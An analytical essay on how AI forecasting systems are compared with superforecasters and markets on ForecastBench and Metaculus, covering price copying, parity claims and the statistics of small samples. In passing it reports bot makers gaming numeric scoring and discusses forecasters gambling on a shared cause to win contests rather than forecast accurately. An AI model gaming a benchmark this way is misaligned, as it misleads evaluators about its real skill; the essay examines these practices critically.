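Most ForecastBench entrants see a recent market price next to each market question, and subtracting the market's error from their scores does not show who copied that price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) explains that when forecasters have answered the same questions, the subtraction takes the same amount off every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A model that copies a good price still ranks above one that works out a slightly worse forecast itself.

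Whether it is a fault for a system to rely on market prices depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants the best available probability should welcome a system that uses them. But many decisions depend on questions that no market covers, and a system that has only learned to copy prices won't help with those.

Dominus, a pseudonymous writer who published the code for the analysis, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying market prices. Submitting the market price from the due date would give an adjusted score of exactly zero and, with the August anchor, an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its Brier score was worse by 0.0076 on the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices. Copying that older price would therefore give an index of 70.93. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that, and the best-placed AI system, from the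 forecasting company Cassi AI, scored 5.67 points higher. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

A model without tools could not reach 72.26 by copying, because the prompts contain only the older price. Dominus says nobody could, but a system with web access can look up the price again just before the deadline, as Bastani and colleagues had suggested, so the higher line is the fairer test for such systems. Only 34 of the 273 entries scored above it.

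ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median market index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. The models given the price would have scored even higher if they had repeated it unchanged.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries, all with at least 50 resolved market questions, differed from the market by more than chance would explain. With so many tests, some entries will look better than the market through luck, so Dominus applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without it, two looked significantly better, but chance would produce about two such results even if none of the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than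 the market had a real advantage.

The two were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that their p-values need no correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was leading on many of the same market questions.

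Dominus presents the result as a comparison with the older price that forecasters were shown, but the test used ForecastBench's adjusted score, which subtracts the error of the price on the due date. The older price is easier to beat, so a test against it might have found fewer than 442 entries to be worse, and perhaps a few to be better.

A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market lacks. Vaticinus Research tested for this by fitting outcomes to the market price alone, then to the price and the forecast together. If the forecast contains new information, the second fit should be better. In 370,972 forecasts by standard AI models from 25 rounds, the improvement was about 0.001 on the logarithmic score, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. That is like assigning the actual outcome a probability of 70.07% instead of 70%. For the superforecasters,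 the improvement was about 0.09, which is like assigning roughly 77% instead of 70%.

The human figure comes from a single round, and Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems. Research agents submitted by outside teams did somewhat better than the standard models, but Vaticinus considers that result fragile. The strongest claims for AI forecasting are about such agents, so the near-zero figure for standard models doesn't refute those claims.

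Murphy compared several agents with a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, without a language model. In a test on past questions, Murphy's agent beat the baseline by 3.4 index points overall. Its lead was clear on dataset questions, but its 2.3-point lead on market questions could have been chance.

### How an index can fall when the forecasts stay the same

In April 2026 the superforecasters had a market index of 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, even though they had made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and had not changed them. Dominus traced the fall to the anchor, which rose by about 37% in four months as questions that had been harder for the market joined the pool. The table shows the calculation, with the April anchor calculated from the published scores.

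| | 9 April 2026 | 10–11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

Every forecaster on the leaderboard gets the same anchor, so changing it does not alter the ranking on market questions. Cassi moved ahead of the superforecasters in late June because its adjusted score, −0.0220 by August, was better than theirs. But neither the scores nor the gaps between forecasters can be compared across dates. The superforecasters' lead over a forecaster that copies the market price on the due date shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 points, although their performance had not changed.

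Percentages based on these scores have the same weakness. In April, Good Judgment converted the two indices back to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With the August anchor, the same adjusted scores would become about 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI system's error would be about a third larger.

### The dispute over parity

When Karger and colleagues first compared superforecasters with AI models in 2024, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). In October 2025 they still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected parity for November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, superforecasters expected it to take longer, with a median estimate that AI would beat the ForecastBench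 human score by 2028.

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It based this on tests of whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first AI system the institute had named as ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers systems still in the 50-day wait for the main one.

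A p-value of 0.41 means that, if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it is not strong evidence of equality, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. Half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from only 57 resolved market questions, and the other half comes from 521 dataset questions. On the April leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, the 95% interval for their overall index ran from 69.2 to 72.7, a width of 3.5 points. The best AI score had risen by only 2.4 points in the year to October 2025, so the comparison could miss a gap equal to a year of AI progress.

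The institute noted that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, and that the statistical link between their questions and the newer ones becomes less reliable with time. It also cautioned that results could shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI leading them.

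Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and holds the trademark on the word, replied a week later that the AI systems had been compared with a snapshot of superforecaster performance from July 2024. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which Hatch wrote for Good Judgment, quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

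Because the human forecasts are older, the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment and its assumptions. The age difference does not by itself favour either side, since both forecast events that were still in the future. However, Good Judgment points out that the dataset questions were a new format for the superforecasters in 2024, while AI teams have since had time to study the templates and data sources and tune their systems to them.

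Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under time pressure, largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their answers. It cites research in which teams did better than individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 announcement made the opposite complaint, that comparing one AI model with the median of several people favours the people, because a median is usually more accurate than any one member of the group. That objection has less force for Cassi's system, which combines several models. The human score is therefore hard for a single forecaster to match, but a well-organised team could probably beat it.

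One respondent to the institute's survey pointed out that AI developers can enter new systems every two weeks against one fixed human score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* includes the remark that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April. Luck is a less likely explanation for 17 submissions at once, although several came from the same developers and were probably not independent.

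It is also still disputed whether the leading systems add any information beyond market prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and wrote in one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The test covered only one narrow and heavily traded subject, so it is weak evidence about the variety of questions on ForecastBench.

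Evidence from outside ForecastBench makes rough parity plausible. Wilson reports a near-tie for summer 2026 on Metaculus, where professionals and bots did answer the same questions, though Good Judgment does not regard the Metaculus professionals as equivalent to its superforecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reversed an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and judged them close to human performance. De Neufville had by then begun working with an AI forecasting company.

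The institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026. On 19 November, after talking to some of its researchers, Alexander still cited the July announcement, not a new survey of people, as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench. A new survey would let people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so their scores could be compared without a difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment warns that another one-off survey would start to go out of date immediately, and would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their answers. Either format would still need a version with no access to market prices, either in the prompts or online, to show how well people and AI systems forecast when they have no price to copy.

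## How chance in the outcomes limits what a score can show

Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, luck can put the worse one ahead. This becomes less likely as the number of questions grows, and we can use the formula for the Brier score to calculate how many are enough.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event has probability π, and two forecasters give it probabilities *p* and *q*. For an outcome *o*, the second forecaster's Brier score exceeds the first's by

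(*q* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)² = *q*² − *p*² − 2*o*(*q* − *p*)

Only *o* is left to chance. It is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation (the typical distance from its average) is √(π(1 − π)). The formula multiplies *o* by 2(*q* − *p*), so the standard deviation of the difference in scores is

2|*p* − *q*|√(π(1 − π))

The chance term in the expected Brier score is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels, and the average difference between their scores is (*q* − π)² − (*p* − π)².

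Suppose two forecasters predict an event that has a 60% chance of happening. One correctly says 60% and the other says 70%. If the event happens, the second forecaster scores better by 0.07, and if it doesn't, the second scores worse by 0.13. The overconfident forecaster therefore gets the better score on 60% of such questions. The second forecaster's score is worse by 0.01 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is about 0.098, nearly ten times as large.

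Over *n* independent questions of this kind, the expected gap stays at 0.01, while the standard deviation of the average gap, called its standard error, shrinks to 0.098/√*n*. Researchers usually treat a gap as significant when it is about twice its standard error. For the expected gap to reach that size,

*n* = (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 384

Even with 384 questions, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of a significant lead, because the observed gap will be smaller than expected about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) takes about 750 questions. The table gives the number of questions for other sizes of the second forecaster's error, still assuming that each event has a 60% chance and the first forecaster is exactly right.

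| Second forecaster's error | Expected gap in Brier score | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 96 | 190 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 384 | 750 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,536 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 9,600 | 19,000 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. With 100 questions, a forecaster who is off by 20 percentage points on every question still has almost an even chance of going undetected.

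Weak forecasters are easier to tell apart. If one says 70% and the other 80% when the truth is 60%, about 43 questions are enough for the expected gap between their scores to reach two standard errors, because an extra ten points of error worsens a score more when the forecast is already further from the truth. Luck therefore matters most at the top of a leaderboard, where the forecasters are all good and the differences between them are small.

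### When questions share a cause

These numbers assume that outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of real questions often share causes. A recession, for example, affects unemployment, interest rates, share prices and elections.

If the score differences on any two questions have correlation ρ, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of their average over *n* questions is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent questions. The *n* questions are therefore worth only

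*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This figure is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.02, 400 questions are worth about 45. A correlation of 0.02 is hard to notice. For two events that each have a 50% chance, it means that they turn out the same way 51% of the time instead of 50%.

Adding questions soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.02, 4,000 questions give as much information as 49 independent ones, and no number of questions can give more than 50 independent ones would. The forecasters in the example needed 384 independent questions, so no number of questions could distinguish them with confidence unless ρ was below about 0.0026.

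When two forecasters are compared, the correlation that matters is between their score differences on different questions, and it depends on the forecasters as well as the events. A recession moves all the differences in the same direction if one forecaster is more pessimistic than the other about every economic question, but much of the correlation cancels out if each is the more pessimistic one on some of the questions.

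### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's contests between its Pro Forecasters and AI bots avoid many of the problems of comparing people with AI systems, but they are small. In spring 2026, 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, competed in a tournament with 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The organisers randomly picked about a third of the questions for ten professionals to answer too, which gave 99 questions for the comparison.

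The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The human team included all ten professionals, and the bot team included the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing the bots by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions.

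The head-to-head score on each question is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. An average of −20 is like the bots giving the actual outcome a probability of 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. The table shows every season so far. Wilson reports the summer 2026 score with a p-value of 0.935, from which its approximate interval follows.

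| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The true gap between the bots and the professionals may not have changed by mid-2025, as Metaculus pointed out at the time, even though the bots seemed to be falling further behind. All of the first four intervals include −15. The 93 shared questions in Q2 2025 were enough to show that the professionals were ahead (p = 0.00001), but not whether the gap was widening or narrowing.

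The contest had also changed. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the next two added numeric and multiple-choice ones. In Q2 2025 the bots scored −32.9 on the multiple-choice questions, although there were only 17 of them. The professionals said they had learned to work as a team. Metaculus ran a bot on OpenAI's GPT-4o with only small changes over the four seasons, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96. This is weak evidence that the other bots were improving, even though the professionals' lead did not shrink.

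The bots' gain of almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The interval also became much narrower, although the number of questions barely changed. This is probably because the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals', since two forecasters who nearly agree get nearly the same score whatever happens.

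It is much harder to tell who was ahead in 2026. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, it would take about 850 questions, or more than eight seasons of 99 questions, for the lead to equal two standard errors. If the true lead were 0.26 points and scores varied as much as they did in summer, the contest would need about 600 times as many questions as it had to reach the same threshold.

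The summer result is compatible with the bot team being anywhere from 6 points behind to 6 points ahead. Being 6 points behind is like giving the actual outcome 66% instead of 70%. These intervals also assume that the questions are independent. If the correlation between questions were ρ = 0.02, the 99 spring questions would give only as much information as 33 independent ones, and the spring interval would widen to about −7.5 to 5.

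Counting wins instead of averaging scores would have given a different impression. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would be unusual if each team were equally likely to win each one (p ≈ 0.01). But when the bots won, they tended to win by larger margins. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example also won most of the questions, so winning more often is not good evidence of being the better forecaster.

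The bots did best on numeric questions in spring, leading by 3.47 points. Some of that lead may not reflect forecasting skill. Metaculus found that some bot makers had raised their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting no probability on the fractions in between, which people using the website could not easily do. Metaculus converts such questions to another format when it discovers the problem.

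### Why bots could still win the Metaculus Cup

AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), no AI had won the Cup before. The professionals narrowly led the bots in another contest that season, but the two contests measure different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

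In the Cup, people and bots forecast on a new batch of topical questions each week. The autumn 2026 edition, which Metaculus opened in August, has $5,000 in prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives figures for three earlier editions, which drew between 539 and 1,130 entrants. Only 42 to 54 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is easier for a bot than for someone with a job. In each edition, a bot run by Metaculus had the same rank among these regulars as in the whole field, so everyone who finished ahead of it was a regular. The serious competition in the Cup is therefore a few dozen forecasters.

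To win the Cup, a bot has to beat each of these forecasters individually. In the other contest, the bots face the combined forecast of ten professionals whom Metaculus chose for their records. Nine of those professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer 2026. The gap between the teams changed by only about one point between the two seasons (p = 0.784), but small differences in score can move individuals several places.

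Luck also affects who comes first more than it affects a team's average. De Neufville reported that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Cup. If those ten forecasters had been equally skilled, AI systems would have taken both of the top two places 22% of the time by chance. De Neufville compared such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests, despite working with a company whose bot had come third in the spring Cup. The Cup result is good evidence that the best bots can compete with strong human forecasters, but it does not show that they are better than a team of professionals.

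### Gambling on a shared cause

Correlated outcomes also give forecasters a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that has to predict in September 2024 what will happen in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student-loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. The system can gamble by assuming one candidate wins and answering every question accordingly, whereas an honest forecaster would average the probabilities under each winner.

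An example with coins shows why gambling can help a forecaster in a contest. Before the contest, someone secretly picks one of two coins, with equal probability, and uses it for every flip. One coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other lands heads one-third of the time. One gambler always gives heads a probability of 2/3, and another always gives it 1/3. The honest forecaster says 1/2 because they don't know which coin is in use. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores per flip (lower is better).

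| Forecaster | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles on heads | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Gambles on tails | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Honest | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster scores best on average but, with enough flips, almost always comes second. Each gambler comes first half the time. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so honesty gives the best expected score, but it does not give the best chance of finishing first, which is what matters if the winner takes the prize or the publicity. The correlation between any two flips is 1/9, so even a million of them are only as useful as nine independent flips for judging the gamblers.

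Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who used this strategy, structuring the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. The winner also considered how many rivals were making similar predictions. Paleka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that forecasters can improve their chance of winning by contradicting their rivals, even when the outcomes are independent.

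In 2025 it was unclear whether AI forecasters gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues thought models then might be too inconsistent to keep to one assumption across many questions. But a model can benefit from a gamble without any strategy. If it consistently overrates one party's chances and that party wins, it will do well on every question that depends on the election.

### The winner's curse

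With many entrants, some will probably have a bias that happens to suit the period. The top score is then likely to overstate the winner's skill, an effect known as the winner's curse. If 100 equally skilled forecasters had independent luck, the best would finish about 2.5 standard errors above their true level on average. That gap would look significant in a test designed for a single forecaster chosen in advance.

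In the spring 2026 bot tournament, the 95% intervals of the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, so luck alone would put the best of 100 equal bots about 5 points above the rest. Each of the top ten averaged between 13 and 19 points, where zero is the average for the field, so they were clearly better than most of their rivals. But their averages were all within 6 points of each other, and luck could account for much of their order.

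Two other bots had averages that would have put them in the top five, but they had answered only 51 and 137 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total points instead, which makes it harder to win with a short lucky run, but it also gives a poor rank to a good forecaster who leaves many questions unanswered.

Choosing the best team after seeing the results creates the same bias. In spring, teams of two to ten bots all did about equally well against the professionals, with the four-bot team slightly ahead. Reporting only that team's result would make the bots look better than they were. Adding many weaker bots had a much clearer effect. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

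### Models that err together

AI systems also share some of their luck, because they often make the same mistakes. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) had six leading models predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. The models could search the web and all received the same files on the teams. For each match, they predicted the result, the score and five other outcomes people commonly bet on.

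On average, the models predicted the result (a win for either side or a draw after 90 minutes) correctly in 63.9% of cases, but they agreed with one another in 76.0% of matches. If six forecasters were each right 64% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right at least 75% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 66.3% of the time.

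A likely reason is that the models mostly followed the betting market. Each picked the bookmakers' favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches, and always picking the favourite would have been right in 64.4%. Each model also predicted between 8 and 14 draws, when there were 27.

When models make the same mistakes, a small sample can look larger than it is. The models made 12 predictions for the two semi-finals, and only one was right. The bookmakers' favourite also failed to win either match within 90 minutes. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy collapses when teams are evenly matched, citing the fall from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals. Close matches are harder to predict, but the 12 semi-final predictions provide evidence from only two matches.

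A single result also affected the final standings. Models earned 25 points for naming the champion before the tournament, and three of the six chose Spain, which won. One of them, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, finished second with 853 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which chose another team and scored 845. GPT-5.5 earned more points from the 104 matches, so it would have finished ahead of Seed if Spain had lost the final.

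### Separate periods, paired scores and repeated tests

Gambling is less likely to succeed when a benchmark covers several periods with different shared causes. In the coin model, if there are two sets of flips, each with a newly chosen coin, a gambler beats the honest forecaster only by guessing both coins correctly, which has a one in four chance. With three sets, the chance is one in eight. But if eight gamblers enter and each tries a different combination, one of them will still win, so a benchmark with more entrants needs more periods.

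Paleka and colleagues stress that the forecast dates have to change along with the questions. If a system predicts events in both spring and autumn 2025 from what it knew in September 2024, one correct guess about the election will raise its score for both periods.

As one of their checks, Wang and colleagues split the World Cup into halves. Claude won the first half by 14 points, but Seed beat it by 3 in the second. Another method, which gave every match day equal weight, put GPT-5.5 first and Claude fifth. The halves are not fully separate because they involved many of the same teams, but the change of winner is a good reason not to read much into the overall ranking.

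Evaluators can also combine results from separate periods. An average of the spring and summer 2026 contests between professionals and bots, weighted toward the more precise spring result, gives the bots a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This average is only a little more informative than the spring result alone, and it mixes two different sets of bots.

A paired comparison, in which forecasters answer the same questions, brings a much larger gain. In the first example, the forecasters who said 60% and 70% needed 384 shared questions. If they had answered separate sets of questions, with the same 60% chance for every event, each would have needed 1,920, because they would no longer have shared the same lucky or unlucky outcomes. If the questions also differed in difficulty, they would have needed even more.

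The World Cup results show a similar gain from testing both models on the same matches. Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the role of luck. They drew 104 matches at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the standings, and repeated this 10,000 times. Claude came first in 53.6% of these simulated tournaments. It led GPT-5.5 by 22 match points, with a 95% interval from −49 to 94. If the two models had faced separate sets of matches, the interval would have been almost twice as wide, and narrowing it to the same width would have taken about three times as many matches. The interval is narrower with the same matches because shared mistakes affect both scores equally and cancel out in the difference.

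Testing many features requires a stricter threshold for significance. After the spring tournament, Metaculus asked bot makers about their methods and tested whether each of 33 features was related to a bot's score. Four had p-values below 0.05, but one or two would be expected to by chance. The strongest correlation with the score, 0.42, was for using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers 48 bots, and a correlation of 0.42 across 48 bots has a p-value of about 0.003. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0015, so even this result is not significant.

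Metaculus still expects the link with newer models to hold up, because earlier seasons also suggested that the choice of model matters. A correction of this kind matters more when there is little other reason to expect an effect, or when many entrants are competing to look exceptional. The second case applies to Dominus's analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, none of which was significantly better than the market after correction.

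Correcting for the number of tests does not account for models being scored on the same questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, one of which did more reasoning before it answered. The version with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent. But all 16 bots answered the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have decided several of the comparisons at once. A year earlier, more reasoning had helped some models but made OpenAI's o3 worse.

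## What the delay costs and how it is shortened

Asking more questions makes a model's score depend less on luck, but the questions take time to resolve, and the model's successor may be released before the score is reliable. The delay consists of waiting for the events to happen, for enough questions to resolve to rank the model, and for someone to publish the result.

### Three waits

The length of the wait depends on the question. ForecastBench's dataset questions ask about dates between seven days and ten years ahead. A pull request has no set date, so the wait lasts until a maintainer decides on it.

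Ranking a model takes longer than resolving one question. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a new system a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits its forecasts. The full rank, which includes market questions, comes after 50 days. Bastani and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which first took part in the 31 August 2025 round and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October.

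Telling good systems apart takes longer still. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine AI agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. Only 22 of the 36 pairs differed significantly in accuracy, and the four agents behind the leader were indistinguishable. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 season. At that pace, collecting 1,430 would take nearly five seasons, or about 19 months. FutureSearch expects this wait to grow because the differences between models get smaller with each generation.

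Publication adds months to the delay. Forecasting for the spring season ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, on questions that resolved by the end of May. Wilson (2026) published the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September. The summer season ran until early September, and Wilson published its results on 1 December. Bot makers can follow their standings against other bots during a season, but Metaculus keeps the professionals' forecasts private until the tournament is over.

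### What a developer can still decide

OpenAI's releases show how quickly a score can go out of date. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, describes GPT-5.2 Pro as the leading model of December 2025, and was testing GPT-6 Astra by 2 October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between, making at least four new versions in about ten months, or an average of one every 11 weeks or less.

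ForecastBench's ten-day rank arrives early enough for a developer to postpone a release, or to fix a fault before the next round four days later. Three more rounds pass before the full rank arrives. The full rank can still help someone choose a model for a product, but on average the model's next version is only about a month away.

A Metaculus season lasts longer than the average gap between model versions. The best of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 ran on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had released at least three newer versions by the time the analysis came out. The analysis is more useful for findings that may outlast a model. For example, Metaculus again found no clear difference between the search services that bots use, so a developer can reasonably pick a cheap one. Even these findings can come too late for the next season. When Metaculus announced the summer tournament in May, it warned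 that its survey of the spring bot makers would not be ready in time.

The delay also makes it hard to tell whether a change to a forecaster helped. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a developer who changes a bot's prompt and gets the score months later. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have changed, and nobody can rerun the season with the old prompt. Metaculus keeps its own bots fixed all season, but outside developers may update theirs, so an outside bot's score can be an average over several versions. A developer could enter the old and new versions side by side to make the comparison fair, but the scores would still take months to arrive.

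### Why early scores are biased

An early score can be biased as well as noisier than the final one, because "yes" and "no" answers arrive at different speeds. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will X happen before 31 December?", and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. By midyear, about ten of the events have happened, and those questions have resolved "yes". None has resolved "no", because the other events still have six months to happen.

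By midyear, ten questions have resolved, all "yes". A forecaster who said 0.9 every time has a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while one who correctly said 0.2 has 0.64. By the end of the year, 20 questions have resolved "yes" and 80 "no", so the first forecaster scores 0.65 and the second 0.16. Waiting until early December does not remove the bias, because the roughly 18 questions resolved by then are all "yes". The direction of the bias depends on the wording. If the questions asked whether 100 leaders would stay in office all year, only "no" answers could arrive early.

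Adjusting for difficulty by subtracting the market's score does not solve the problem. If the market also gave each event 20%, its midyear score would be 0.64. Subtracting that from the overconfident forecaster's 0.01 gives −0.63, so the forecaster appears much better than the market. At the end of the year, the forecaster's score is 0.49 worse than the market's.

The remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled date, even if the answer arrives earlier. In the example, that leaves nothing to score at midyear, so an unbiased score requires the full wait. Most of ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid the bias because they compare figures on a fixed date. Its market questions are more prone to it. For example, one from Manifold asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and any answer that arrives before 2030 will almost certainly be "yes". Metaculus's mid-season standings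 can also have this bias, but it disappears once every question has come due.

Early scores also favour systems that are good at short-range questions. Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly dataset questions with the shortest horizons. This is unavoidable because only the seven-day dataset forecasts have come due after ten days, so the preliminary leaderboard ranks systems on those. After 50 days, a new system's results include 30-day forecasts but not 90-day ones.

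### How stable early rankings are

The Forecasting Research Institute chose a 50-day delay after studying how quickly its rankings stabilise. Dominus reports that, in that study, the correlation for market rankings levels off at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean no change in the order. About 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. With 273 entries, as in August 2026, that would mean about 20 of the top 68 dropping out. The ranking is therefore good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to identify the best one.

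The Forecasting Research Institute also considers the ten-day results robust. Yet three of the four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters in those results in March 2026 soon dropped in the ranking. Both can be true because a ranking can be stable overall while systems with nearly equal scores keep changing places. The comparison with superforecasters depends on these small differences in score.

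A stable ranking can also be wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the overconfident forecaster leads from the first "yes" in January until 30 December, so a study comparing the March and June rankings would find perfect agreement.

### Asking about the near future

The simplest way to shorten the wait is to ask about events only days or weeks away, as Metaculus does in its two-week MiniBench contests. The results apply to longer forecasts only if the same systems are good at both, and there is little evidence on whether they are.

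An analysis on niplav.site covered human forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions. Questions that stayed open longer were no harder on average, with correlations between length and error of −0.01 and −0.05. But forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than those made shortly before. People may choose easier subjects for long-range questions, which could explain both results. These figures don't measure whether the same forecasters did best at both ranges.

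FutureSearch tested this more directly by running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with two sets of supporting software, its own and Anthropic's. On questions 30 days ahead, the two versions tied (p = 0.95). At 60 days, the version with Anthropic's software had a Brier score of 0.154, while FutureSearch's stayed at about 0.145 (p = 0.03), a difference that a 30-day test would have missed. The version with Anthropic's software was ahead on 51% of individual questions overall, but its bad misses were larger. This was one of many comparisons FutureSearch ran, it used past questions, and the company's own product won, so it shows that skill may not carry over to longer horizons but not how often that happens.

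Forecasts with much longer horizons cannot be tested quickly. A backtest returns grades within hours, but a backtest of ten-year forecasts would have to start from a date ten years ago, and FutureSearch notes that every current model learned about the years since then in training.

### Scoring open questions against the market

Another option is to grade unresolved questions against the latest market price as if it were the outcome, as Karger and colleagues did in the original ForecastBench.

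The method works if the price is accurate. If the market price *m* is the true probability given everything known at the time, a forecast of *p* can expect a final Brier score of

(*p* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The last term is the same for everyone, so ranking forecasters by (*p* − *m*)² gives their expected final order. This also removes the bias from early "yes" answers. At midyear in the example, each of the 90 open events still has about an 11% chance of happening. The table shows the average Brier scores if the market price is also 11%.

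| | Always says 0.9 | Correctly says 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Midyear, resolved questions only | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Midyear, open questions scored against the market | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| End of year | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The gap of 0.49 in the second row is already the same as at the end of the year.

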